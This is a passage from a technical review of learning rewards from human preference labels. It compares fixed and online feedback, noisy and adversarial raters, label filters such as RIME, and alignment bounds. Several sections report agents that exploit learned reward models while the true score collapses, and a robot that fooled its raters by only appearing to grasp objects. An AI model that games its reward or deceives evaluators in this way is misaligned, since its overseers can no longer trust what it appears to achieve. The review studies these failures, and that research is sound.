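| Labels per run | 700 | 5,500 (5,000 if all came at the start) |
| Runs per task | 5 | 3 |
| Labels on an untrained agent in the normal method | 175 | 500 |

In the normal method, the remaining labels arrived at a falling rate while the agent trained. In the ablation, no more labels arrived, so the reward model learned only from the clumsy behaviour of an agent at the start of training. Christiano and colleagues also removed variable-length episodes from all tasks, so agents could not benefit from the length bias that helped offline agents on the Hopper recordings.

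The paper shows the results as learning curves without scores, and its text singles out the early-labels condition as performing poorly. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points. An agent that returns every ball forever has a true return near zero, midway between −21 for losing every point and +21 for winning every point. The agent probably stopped improving there because the early clips came from an untrained player that missed nearly every ball, so they contained many lost points and hardly any scored ones. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing is bad, but it can't learn much about scoring.

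In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain the failure slightly differently. If feedback stops early, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations with no labels, where the reward model overestimates some rewards. On this account the reward model rewarded long rallies, whereas Christiano and colleagues describe a model that had captured only part of the true reward. Both explanations could be right, and neither requires any label to be wrong.

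### Correct labels, wrong rewards

Outside the labelled clips, training pushes the agent towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate.

Suppose raters have judged one behaviour that is worth 1 point, and the reward model scores it correctly. The agent can also try 100 unjudged behaviours that are all worth 0. The model's errors on these average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions averages about 2.5, so the agent almost always chooses a worthless behaviour over the good one. With 10,000 unjudged behaviours, the highest prediction averages about 3.9, so an agent that searches more widely finds larger errors.

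A noise test with fixed feedback has to separate this loss from the harm done by wrong labels. If an agent scores 100 with correct online labels, 60 with correct fixed labels and 50 with noisy fixed labels, the noise lowered its score by 10 points. Comparing the noisy fixed run with the online run would wrongly attribute a 50-point drop to noise. The right baseline is the same clips with correct labels, which Kharyal and colleagues used in the R4 test.

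The size of the loss depends on which clips the fixed set contains. The 2017 ablation is close to the worst case because its clips came only from the start of training. The R4 test took clips from all stages of an agent's training, so its reward model had to extrapolate much less.

Language models have the same problem. A reward model usually learns from answers by the starting model, while training keeps moving the policy further from that model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) introduces a method that periodically retrains the reward model using only the old labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarisation and chatbot training. The method does not correct raters' mistakes, so those mistakes would not explain the improvement.

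### What the study did about rater errors

The simulated rater in the ablation always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Christiano and colleagues did not flip any of its labels. The 10% chance of a random answer is only an assumption in the loss function.

Real errors came only from human raters, mostly contractors, who gave feedback throughout training in a single run per task. On the robot tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as simulated ones. On most Atari games, they did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. Human raters did better than the simulated rater in the racing game Enduro, where they rewarded any progress towards passing another car.

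Christiano and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the weaker Atari results: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and an uneven pace of work that concentrated labels in narrow parts of the game. The third reason concerns which data were labeled, and the experiment can't separate its effect from those of the other two.

No run combined fixed collection with human labels or with deliberately wrong ones. The study therefore shows that early fixed collection hurts performance when labels are correct, and roughly how much human labelling reduces it when collection is online. It doesn't show whether wrong labels do more damage with fixed or online collection.

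### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

A fixed dataset could instead cover the whole history of a successful agent. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested something close to this in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with human demonstrations and up to 6,800 online comparisons from an error-free simulated rater. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

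The new agents had a finished reward model from the beginning, but they did not significantly outperform the agents trained online in any game. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As these agents trained, the predicted reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed.

Ibarz and colleagues trace some of this to timing. Their reward models generally matched the true reward closely over spans of 1,000 steps but less closely over spans of 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment. The first agent may never have found these loopholes, or the rater may have marked them down when it did. A new agent explores differently, so it may find them when there is no rater to mark them down.

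McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for causes in HalfCheetah. They varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five new agents on each frozen reward model. The first agent performed better with more training, but the new agents performed worse.

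A likely reason is that the better first agent produced mostly clips of good running, so its reward model was trained on few examples of the transition from bad running to good, which is where a new agent has to start. McKinney and colleagues did not find the same effect of training time in their small grid worlds. In one of those, however, averaging five reward models stopped new agents from doing worse than the originals, because the average gave fewer spuriously high rewards in places the data did not cover.

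Frozen rewards don't always fail. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a similar test, in which new agents trained on hand-written rewards that earlier preference feedback had corrected. These agents mostly did well, but in a glucose-monitoring task their performance got worse when they trained for much longer than the agent used to make the corrections. A noise test with fixed feedback could therefore give different results depending on how long the agents train, even with the same labels.

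### Queries about behaviour the agent has left behind

Online feedback can also cover the wrong behaviour, because many methods choose clips from stored experience and a rater may be judging things the agent no longer does. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this first with an agent that had to cross a square to reach a goal. The rater answered only eight comparisons, one at a time. Clips chosen at random, or by disagreement between reward models, typically came from places the current policy was unlikely to visit. The agent learned faster when the clips came from its recent behaviour.

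They then changed only how PEBBLE chose clips on three walking and running tasks. PEBBLE's usual method selected clips whose actions were unlikely under the current policy. Using recent clips instead made the actions much more likely under that policy and clearly improved the agents' returns.

Hu and colleagues built this into QPA, one of the methods that Kharyal and colleagues later compared with R4. On most tasks, QPA picks clips from the last 10 trajectories, while PEBBLE picks from the last 100. The table shows average true returns over five runs.

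| Task and number of labels | Trained on true reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah-run, 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Quadruped-run, 1,000 | 660 | 410 | 496 |
| Humanoid-stand, 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |

The choice of clips explains only part of QPA's lead, because QPA also trains more on recent experience and cuts each labelled pair into many shorter ones. Returns also often varied by more than 100 points between runs. But QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of its queries came from the whole store of experience, which supports the view that the choice of clips contributes to its lead.

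Hu and colleagues also give a bound on the error in the agent's estimates of future return, averaged over the states and actions its current policy visits:

$$\text{average error} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Here ε is the reward model's average error on those same states and actions, γ is the discount factor, and α is the error from estimating returns imperfectly under the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the reward error by 100. Errors elsewhere don't appear in it at all. (The proof treats the mix of visited states as constant from one step to the next, and Hu and colleagues offer the bound as intuition.)

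The 2017 result seems to conflict with the HalfCheetah results, where concentrating labels on the agent's current behavior made the reward model worse for training other agents. But the 2017 result is about the agent being trained while labels are collected, and recent clips help that agent. A reward model meant for later agents needs broader data.

Hu and colleagues used a simulated rater that made no errors, so their main results don't show how wrong labels affect QPA. A wrong label could do more harm under QPA than under PEBBLE because it concerns behaviour that the agent is still producing, but the later labels that might correct it would also be more relevant. In a small test with 100 human preferences on cheetah-run, QPA still learned faster than PEBBLE.

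### Does continuing feedback correct its own errors?

Online feedback can correct a reward model that overrates bad behaviour, because the rater sees that behaviour. Leike and colleagues made this argument in 2017. Cabi and colleagues saw such a correction in their robot project, and the Atari results also support the argument. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation of the reward model only when they froze it. With online feedback, they sometimes saw the score drop while the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels, but the drops were temporary.

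The same argument came up in the comments on *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI. The essay argues that training on a learned reward will fail if the agent can exploit the reward model. One reader objected that with online feedback, a weak reward model only means that more labels are needed, as long as the agent can't fool the human raters. Someone replied that this was partly right, but that the number of extra labels could be enormous. Image classifiers and other models remain easy to fool even after developers retrain them on many examples of their own failures.

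Both sides of that exchange assume a reliable rater. In practice, the new labels come from the same fallible person as the old ones. A rater who pressed the wrong button by accident will probably label similar behaviour correctly next time, but one who misunderstands what is on screen will probably repeat the mistake. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. Given more comparisons from the same view, the raters would have rewarded this behaviour again. The developers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the raters judge depth.

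Ibarz and colleagues saw shared errors persist in their runs with human raters, even though feedback continued throughout. In Pong, the annotator prioritized hitting the ball over scoring, and the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. The 2017 agent had a similar fault, rallying without trying to win, but early clips with correct labels caused it. Someone who saw only the two agents' play could easily attribute both faults to the same cause.

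Correcting mistakes also takes time. In the human runs, new labels arrived about every 1.2 million steps, compared with every 100,000 for the simulated rater, so an agent could exploit a mistake for much longer before anyone saw it. The labelling rate fell during training, and by the published schedule only about 530 of the 6,800 labels came in the last fifth of a run. Ibarz and colleagues kept every old label in the training set, so later answers had to outweigh a wrong one. The 2017 Atari runs kept only the latest 3,000 labels, which eventually removed old mistakes along with old correct answers.

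Finally, the loop corrects overrated behaviour much more readily than underrated behaviour. The agent repeats behaviour that the reward model overrates, which gives raters more chances to correct it, but raters may get no further clips of underrated behaviour because the agent avoids it. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game full of deadly traps, the annotator marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death. The agent became passive, which left it little chance of producing the risky but successful play that might have led the annotator to change the reward.

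## Noisy labels during online training

The 2017 ablation kept every label correct and varied only when the raters gave them. A line of work that began in 2021 keeps the feedback online but introduces wrong labels. An agent trains while a simulated rater with a known fault judges its behaviour, so any drop in performance combines the label effect with the data effect. Nearly all of the experiments use PEBBLE or a method built on it.

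### PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, wanted an online method that needs few labels. Training goes like this:

1. Before anyone gives a label, the agent explores. Its only reward is the logarithm of the distance between its current state and the k-th nearest state it has already visited, so it learns to do many different things.
2. The rater compares pairs of clips, and three reward models learn from the answers.
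3. The agent trains on the learned reward with SAC, reusing its old experience with recomputed rewards.
4. Steps 2 and 3 alternate until the label budget runs out.

The exploration phase gives the rater more varied behavior to compare, because an untrained agent mostly flails and its clips look alike. On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward, using 1,400 comparisons from an error-free rater. It also trained a simulated hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons made by its developers. However, with so few labels, each wrong one is a larger share of the total.

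### Five faulty raters

In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE with five kinds of rater, each with a single fault. They ran two locomotion tasks and two robot-arm tasks ten times each. PEBBLE did fairly well when the rater skipped pairs or called them equal, but often did poorly when the rater could give wrong answers.

They published these results as charts. The best source for exact figures is *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which tests PEBBLE with four of the five faults. The table gives true returns averaged over five runs, out of a maximum of 1,000.

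| Fault | What the rater does | Walker-walk | Quadruped-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Prefers the clip with the higher true reward | 877 | 620 |
| Mistakes | Flips 10% of its answers | 749 | 292 |
| Short memory | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | 763 | 623 |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips are poor | 904 | 776 |
| Calling pairs equal | Declares a tie if the clips are close | 931 | 743 |
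| Random choice | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry formula | – | – |

Flipping 10% of the answers reduced PEBBLE's return by 15% on Walker-walk and 53% on Quadruped-walk. On the robot-arm tasks, success at pressing a button fell from 100% to 93%. Success at hammering barely changed, from 37.5% to 36.6%, but it was already low with correct labels.

Ties and skipped pairs seem to have helped on Quadruped-walk, in both studies. Metcalf and colleagues suspected the same of their crowd's ties.

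The amount of harm from random choice is more surprising, because the Bradley-Terry loss already assumes this kind of error. But the loss only helps if there are enough labels for the errors to average out. This rater errs most often on close pairs, and an agent that can't yet walk produces mostly close pairs. The rater therefore makes most of its errors early in training, when the reward model has few other labels to learn from.

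### A rater that changes with the agent

The raters that skip pairs or call them equal need a threshold for what counts as poor or close. Rewards differ in size from task to task, so Lee and colleagues tied the threshold to the agent's own performance:

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

Here $H$ is the clip length, $T$ is the episode length and $R_{\text{avg}}$ is the current policy's average return. The threshold is thus a tenth of the current policy's average reward over one clip.

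With clips of 50 steps and episodes of 1,000, the threshold is 0.5 when the agent's average return is 100 and 4.5 when it is 900. If two clips have true totals of 40 and 43, the rater prefers the second early in training but calls them equal later.

This is a sensible way to imitate a person whose standards rise, but it complicates comparisons, because two learning methods that use the "same" rater get different labels for the same pair once one agent outperforms the other. A dataset labelled in advance has no current policy, so the experimenter would have to choose a fixed value for $R_{\text{avg}}$.

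### RIME: filtering by disagreement

RIME adds a filter to PEBBLE for detecting wrong labels. The filter computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. When a label marks one option as preferred, this divergence equals the label's cross-entropy loss, so it is large when the model gave the label a low probability.

The filter keeps labels whose divergence is below a lower threshold and reverses those whose divergence is above 6.9, which means the model gave them a probability under 0.1%. Training uses the kept and reversed labels and leaves out the rest.

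Cheng and colleagues derive the lower threshold from a simple argument. Suppose the loss on every correct label is at most ρ. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$, so it gives each wrong answer at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$. The divergence of a wrong label is therefore at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

If ρ is 0.1, for example, every wrong label has a divergence of at least 2.35, so wrong labels are easy to tell from correct ones. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it kept in the previous update. It also adds a margin that grows with the spread of the divergences and shrinks over training, so the filter keeps more labels early on and when new clips are unfamiliar.

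However, the two groups separate only if ρ is below 0.69, which means that the reward model already gives every correct answer a probability above one half. The filter is therefore guaranteed to find the wrong labels only when filtering is no longer necessary.

RIME's second addition, a warm start, is meant to give the filter a better starting point. During the exploration phase, RIME trains the reward model to predict the exploration bonus. The policy, the reward model and the agent's estimates of future return can then carry over into the next phase, whereas PEBBLE keeps only the policy and resets the estimates.

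### Results up to 30% noise

Cheng and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels at random on six tasks, with ten runs each. Averaged over five noise levels, RIME scored 838 on Walker-walk against 692 for PEBBLE, and 416 on Quadruped-walk against 209. RIME also did better on all three robot-arm tasks, but on Cheetah-run the two scored about the same, at 602 and 605.

These averages overstate how well both methods withstand noise, because the number of labels rose with the noise. At 20% noise and above, each run received at least twice as many labels as at 10%, and the hammer task received four times as many at 30%. The paper acknowledges this and also reports runs with a constant number of labels. The table shows returns for the first two tasks and success rates for the last two.

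| Task and method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk, PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| Walker-walk, RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped-walk, PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| Quadruped-walk, RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button-press, PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| Button-press, RIME | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| Hammer, RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

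RIME has a clear advantage at 20% noise. At 30%, it still leads on two tasks but does no better than PEBBLE on the others. So the claim that RIME withstands 30% noise holds mainly when the engineer can collect more labels.

Beyond that, more labels help less. With 45% of labels wrong, RIME scored 164 on Walker-walk with 1,000 labels and 313 with 10,000. A likely reason is that the filter can barely distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. A model that has fitted the average of such labels assigns a probability of 55% to the right answer and 45% to the wrong one, so the divergence is 0.60 for a correct label and 0.80 for a wrong one. At 10% noise, the divergences are 0.11 and 2.30.

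Simpler remedies gave mixed results at 30% noise. In runs with the larger label budget, the mean absolute error, which Luu and colleagues used for ratings, raised PEBBLE's success at pressing the button from 22% to 71%, but raised its return on Walker-walk only from 431 to 453. Label smoothing hardly helped anywhere, as *B-Pref* had already found. Methods designed to need fewer labels than PEBBLE were more affected by noise. One of them, SURF, which trains partly on the reward model's own confident predictions, averaged a return of 211 on Walker-walk.

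Cheng and colleagues also had five students with no robotics background teach the hopper to do backflips, with 100 comparisons per run. Each student labelled clips from RIME and PEBBLE in shuffled order without knowing which was which. Nearly 40% of their answers disagreed with a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned consecutive backflips and clearly beat PEBBLE. When 40% of labels were flipped at random on Cheetah-run, RIME scored only 247. The tasks differ, but the students' errors were probably not spread evenly over all pairs, and some may have been reasonable opinions about what makes a good backflip.

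### How wrong filtering compounds

The filter uses the reward model's predictions to decide which labels to keep, and the reward model learns from those labels. If the hopper's reward model has come to favour headlong dives, it might give a wobbly stand only a 30% chance of being preferred to a dive. When a rater correctly prefers the stand, the label's divergence is 1.2, which can be enough for the filter to leave it out. A wrong label favouring the dive passes easily. The next update makes the model more confident that the dive is better, and if its confidence reaches 99.9%, the filter starts to turn correct labels into wrong ones.

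With online feedback, the damage spreads further because the next batch contains fewer examples of standing, and so less of the evidence that could correct the model. The process can reverse, since RIME rechecks every stored label at each update and can readmit one it had left out, but only after the model's prediction changes.

The results on Walker-walk fit this account, since the filter was of little use there until the reward model had a warm start. With 10% noise, PEBBLE scored 749 alone, 688 with the filter, and 909 with both the filter and the warm start. With 30% noise, the scores were 431, 457 and 741.

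A badly set filter can also be much worse than none. Cheng and colleagues replaced the moving threshold with a fixed one on Walker-walk at 30% noise. A threshold of 0.5 gave a return of 98, compared with 431 for PEBBLE with no filter. A reward model that hasn't yet learned any preference gives each answer a probability of 50%, which is a divergence of 0.69, so this filter would reject nearly every label at the start. The best fixed threshold they tried, 1.1, gave a return of 468.

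The moving threshold eventually becomes strict too. It settled at 0.97 on Walker-walk and 0.71 on the button task, so the filter kept only labels to which the model assigned a probability of at least 38% and 49%, respectively. By then, the reward model on the button task was learning almost entirely from labels that already matched its predictions, which works if those predictions are correct at that point.

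Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, move the judgement from single labels to raters. Their method, also built on PEBBLE, learns a weight $\alpha_k$ for each rater $k$ and predicts that this rater prefers the first clip with probability

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_k (R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function and $R$ is the learned return. The weight becomes positive for a reliable rater and stays near zero for one who guesses. For a rater who consistently answers backwards, it becomes negative, so the method can learn from that rater's answers by reversing them.

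Because of the same circularity, reversing the reward function and every rater's weight would fit the labels exactly as well, but an agent trained on the reversed reward would do the opposite of the task. All raters start with equal weight, so the early updates follow the majority, and the weights then reinforce that direction. In synthetic tests where reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right direction about 99% of the time. It also beat PEBBLE and RIME on four control tasks that included adversarial raters.

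### The filter on fixed labels

With a fixed dataset, the filter's mistakes can still distort the reward model, but they can't affect which clips are in the dataset. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an adaptation of RIME to this setting, called RIME-offline, as a baseline for its own method. RIME-offline trains three networks on 2,000 pairs of clips that human raters labelled in advance. It keeps RIME's tightening threshold and reverses labels above the same limit of 6.9. A policy then learns from the recordings with IQL.

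Averaged over six locomotion datasets from D4RL, RIME-offline scored 67.3, and an ordinary reward model without the filter scored 60.7. On five robot-arm tasks, RIME-offline averaged 62.5 and the ordinary model 62.7. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the human labels for the arm tasks were mostly sound, so the filter removed close but informative pairs instead of errors. This is plausible, though the two methods' scores differed by no more than four points on any arm task. They make the same claim about the locomotion recordings from near-expert policies, but in their table RIME-offline is level with the ordinary model on two of those datasets and 10 points ahead on the third.

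They then flipped more labels in the locomotion datasets, in addition to any errors the human raters had made. For every extra 10% of labels flipped, RIME-offline's score fell by about 2.5 points, while the score of PrefMMT, a transformer without a filter, fell by 6.8. PrefMMT scored 10 points higher than RIME-offline with no extra flips, but lower with 30% extra flips, at 57.0 against 59.8.

The slow decline may be partly due to the datasets rather than robustness. All six are from the Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d collections, where some offline algorithms do well even on negated rewards. Yuan and colleagues did not run a control with wrong rewards, so it is unclear how far the score could have fallen. PrefMMT and RIME-offline also differ in more than the filter, since PrefMMT processes a whole clip and RIME-offline scores one step at a time. A cleaner test would add the same flips to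 the ordinary per-step model.

### Errors that depend on the clips

All of RIME's main tests used uniform noise. A 2026 study by Li and colleagues examined feature-dependent noise, where errors cluster on certain pairs. Their function $N(\tau_1, \tau_2)$, the probability that the rater flips the correct label for a pair, takes four main forms.

**Similarity noise** makes errors likelier when two clips look alike:

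$$N(\tau_1, \tau_2) = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\lVert \phi(\tau_1) - \phi(\tau_2) \rVert^2}\right)$$

Here $\phi$ describes a clip either by its raw states and actions or by a compressed code from a neural network.

**Magnitude noise** affects pairs in which one clip has much larger values of some feature, such as the torque at the joints, on the idea that violent movement confuses people. (The formula printed for this type would flip half of all labels on average, so some further rule must have set the noise level.)

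**Margin noise** flips the labels of the pairs whose predicted returns are closest under the current reward model. At a 40% noise level, it flips the labels of all the closest 40% of pairs and no others.

**Hybrid noise** ranks pairs by a weighted mix of the margin score and one of the other scores.

The tasks were Walker-walk, HalfCheetah-run and Quadruped-walk, with noise levels from 10% to 40% and five runs per setting. The label budget was the same at every noise level. The table shows the final returns of agents trained with RIME. The hybrid in the table combines margin noise with similarity in raw states and actions.

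| Noise | Walker, 10% | Walker, 40% | HalfCheetah, 10% | HalfCheetah, 40% | Quadruped, 10% | Quadruped, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 848 | 120 | 652 | 309 | 575 | 102 |
| Similarity | 777 | 360 | 585 | 270 | 443 | 89 |
| Magnitude | 905 | 271 | 642 | 114 | 568 | 107 |
| Margin | 918 | 113 | 550 | 2 | 460 | 120 |
| Hybrid | 762 | 170 | 562 | 0 | 326 | 91 |

The drop on HalfCheetah at 40%, from 309 under uniform noise to 2 under margin noise, is far too large to be chance, given standard deviations of 102 and 5. Most other differences are less certain. On Quadruped at 10%, for example, the hybrid's 326 is well below 575, but the standard deviations were 179 and 270.

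Walker also provides clear exceptions. Margin noise did no more harm there than uniform noise at any level except 40%, where the difference was tiny. Similarity noise did much less harm than uniform noise at 40%, presumably because similar clips tend to have similar rewards, so misordering them matters little. Across all the types of feature-dependent noise they tried, Li and colleagues found a lower average return than with uniform noise in 83% of comparisons at 10% noise, 46% at 20%, 75% at 30% and 67% at 40%. A one-point difference counts as much as a 300-point difference in these percentages.

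The results for the hybrid that combines magnitude and margin noise call for extra caution. Li and colleagues tried several weights for the mix and report the "optimum" for each task and noise level. If "optimum" means the most harmful weight, chance alone would make this type look worse than the others.

### Was RIME still the best method?

Li and colleagues also ran PEBBLE, SURF and a third method, RUNE, none of which has a filter. They report that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on HalfCheetah, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. RIME looks better by the final returns in their tables. Across eight kinds of noise and four levels, another method had the highest average in 26 of 32 cases on HalfCheetah, 16 on Walker and 9 on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place in about 24 of 32 cases. RIME was therefore the best choice on Quadruped,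 a good one on Walker and an unremarkable one on HalfCheetah.

On HalfCheetah with 40% margin noise, RIME collapsed to 2, while PEBBLE reached 188, RUNE 211 and SURF 171. PEBBLE reached 234 under uniform noise at the same level. Margin noise therefore seems to be a problem for RIME's filter more than for reward learning in general.

This may be because margin noise flips labels on pairs where the model's prediction is near 50%, and the filter can miss those flips. If the model gives the correct answer a 55% probability, the flipped label has a divergence of 0.80. RIME's threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker-walk in the earlier study, so the filter would keep that label. It may still reject correct labels on other pairs where the model is confidently wrong.

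Knowing the type of noise helps a lot. Li and colleagues used the fact that errors fell on similar clips to drop the most similar pairs from RIME's training. This consistently improved its performance on Walker, provided RIME was also given the noise level. Labels from real raters don't come with this information.

### Noise defined by the reward model

Margin noise has no exact counterpart in a dataset labelled in advance, because the experimenter needs a reward model to choose which labels to flip, and online training produces a new one after each round of labels.

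This makes the noise depend on the current reward model. Early in training, the model is so inaccurate that the pairs it scores as close may include a fall and a perfect stride, and flipping those labels does serious harm. The model then learns the wrong order for some of these pairs, and the next round flips labels on the pairs that the updated model is uncertain about. Since $N$ is 1 for the flipped pairs, more labels on them would not help.

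With fixed feedback, an experimenter could fit one reward model, flip the labels on the pairs it scores most closely, and freeze the result. The errors would reflect that model at a single moment and would not move as a new reward model learned. The outcome would also depend on which model the experimenter used to place the errors.

Comparing methods raises a fairness problem even within online training. Each method has its own reward model, so margin noise flips different pairs for RIME than for PEBBLE at the same nominal level. The HalfCheetah results of 2 and 188 were therefore obtained with two different raters. Li and colleagues' similarity noise avoids this because it depends only on the clips, although the two agents still produce different clips.

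Margin noise also doesn't clearly match the errors of any kind of human rater. Raters can't see the reward model's predictions. They may well find the same pairs difficult as the model does, but they would then guess, and be right about half the time. A rater who is always wrong on exactly those pairs is more like an adversary than a tired annotator. Margin noise is therefore a good stress test for a filter, but results under it are a weak guide to the effects of human errors.

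### Vision-language models as raters

A vision-language model, like the Gemini model that Luu and colleagues used, can replace the human rater. It makes mistakes that nobody programmed. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) prompts the model twice for each pair of images. The model first describes the images and compares them with the written goal, and the second prompt has it turn this description into a choice.

Li and colleagues adapted this procedure for three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 VL, and discarded any pair for which the model gave no clear preference. They used two tasks: CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and one where a robot arm pushes a football into a goal. For each model, they also ran a simulated rater with the same share of wrong labels, spread uniformly.

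| Task and model size | Wrong labels | Return, model's labels | Return, uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 7 billion parameters | 46% | −201 | −2,237 |
| CartPole, 32 billion | 7% | −158 | −22 |
| CartPole, 72 billion | 1% | −46 | −23 |
| Football, 7 billion | 46% | 5 | 67 |
| Football, 32 billion | 36% | 301 | 362 |
| Football, 72 billion | 30% | 85 | 3 |

In the first row, the agent still learned to balance the pole from the smallest model's labels, even though 46% of them were wrong. But the same amount of uniform noise made training fail. Li and colleagues explain that most of the model's errors were on images in which the pole leaned at nearly the same angle.

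For example, suppose the model guesses on 92% of the pairs, because the images are so alike, and answers the other 8% correctly. Then 46% of its labels are wrong, but the guesses roughly cancel out, and every label on a clearly different pair is correct. Under uniform noise at 46%, even the most obvious pairs get the right label only 54% of the time.

The other results in the table are less consistent. At 7% wrong labels, the larger model's errors did more harm than uniform ones, and no rater solved the football task. In one football example, the model failed to notice that the ball was already in the goal, a serious error on a pair that a person would find easy. The larger models had only one run each, so these rows are weak evidence. The CartPole result does show that a rater's error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm its errors do.

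That matters because researchers usually measure error rates. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several vision-language models on 100 image pairs per task to see which would make good raters. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task. Whether it erred on near-identical images or on pairs with an obvious answer would affect an agent at least as much as how often it erred.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) tested different error rates by replacing the vision-language model with a simulated rater that flipped a fixed share of its labels at random while a robot arm learned to open a door. The agent learned faster when the labels were more accurate. Even with poor labels, every run beat an agent that had only the sparse task reward.

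The method's design partly protects it from wrong labels. It uses the learned function only for potential shaping, on top of the task's own reward, and this kind of shaping leaves the best policies unchanged. Wrong labels can slow the agent down, but the task reward still marks success correctly. PEBBLE and RIME have no such reward. Random flips may also be a harsher test than the labels a vision-language model would give, if the model's errors on doors, like those on CartPole, fall mostly on pairs where the answer hardly matters.

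## Noisy labels in language-model alignment, offline and online

Developers also train chatbots on preference labels. The policy is a language model, a trajectory is its response to a prompt, and raters compare two responses to the same prompt. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2026) proves upper limits on how much bad labels can worsen such a model's performance, with fixed and with online feedback. Both limits depend on the noise in the same way, but they don't show in which setting noise does more harm. The experiments below don't answer this either, because those that run for several rounds change other things besides the noise.

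In this literature, "offline" usually means both fixed feedback and a policy that learns only from recorded responses, while "online" means online feedback.

### Two bounds

In the offline setting, the starting model (the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$) writes $n$ pairs of responses, and a rater labels each pair. Each label has a probability α of being bad. A bad label can follow any rule, including always choosing the worse response. The bound is

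$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \kappa(\pi^\star)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \alpha\right)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy π, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, and $\pi^\star$ is the policy we compare it with, usually the best one. Training chooses from a set Π of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". The square-root term is the statistical error, which shrinks as $n$ grows.

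The factor $\kappa(\pi^\star)$ depends on coverage. It grows with the square root of

$$C^{\pi^\star} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\right]$$

where τ is a response written by $\pi^\star$. If the best policy always gives one particular answer to a prompt and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, $C^{\pi^\star}$ is 100 and its square root is 10.

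κ also contains the factor $e^{2R_{\max}}$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. It is there because raters almost always agree on a pair with a large reward gap, so the labels say little about how large the gap is. The factor is 7.4 if $R_{\max}$ is 1 and about 22,000 if it is 5. The bound is therefore useful for seeing how the loss scales, but not for predicting the loss of a real chatbot.

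In the online setting, there are $T$ rounds with one label each. The current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. The bound becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) \lesssim \kappa_{\text{cov}}(\Pi)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|T/\delta)}{T}} + \alpha\right)$$

The objective $J_\beta$ is the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is β times the expected value of $\log(\pi(\tau)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau))$. The policy $\pi^\star_\beta$ maximises $J_\beta$.

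The coverage of a dataset no longer appears. Its place goes to a property of the policy class, the coverability coefficient:

$$C_{\text{cov}}(\Pi) = \inf_\mu \sup_{\tau,\, \pi \in \Pi} \frac{\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

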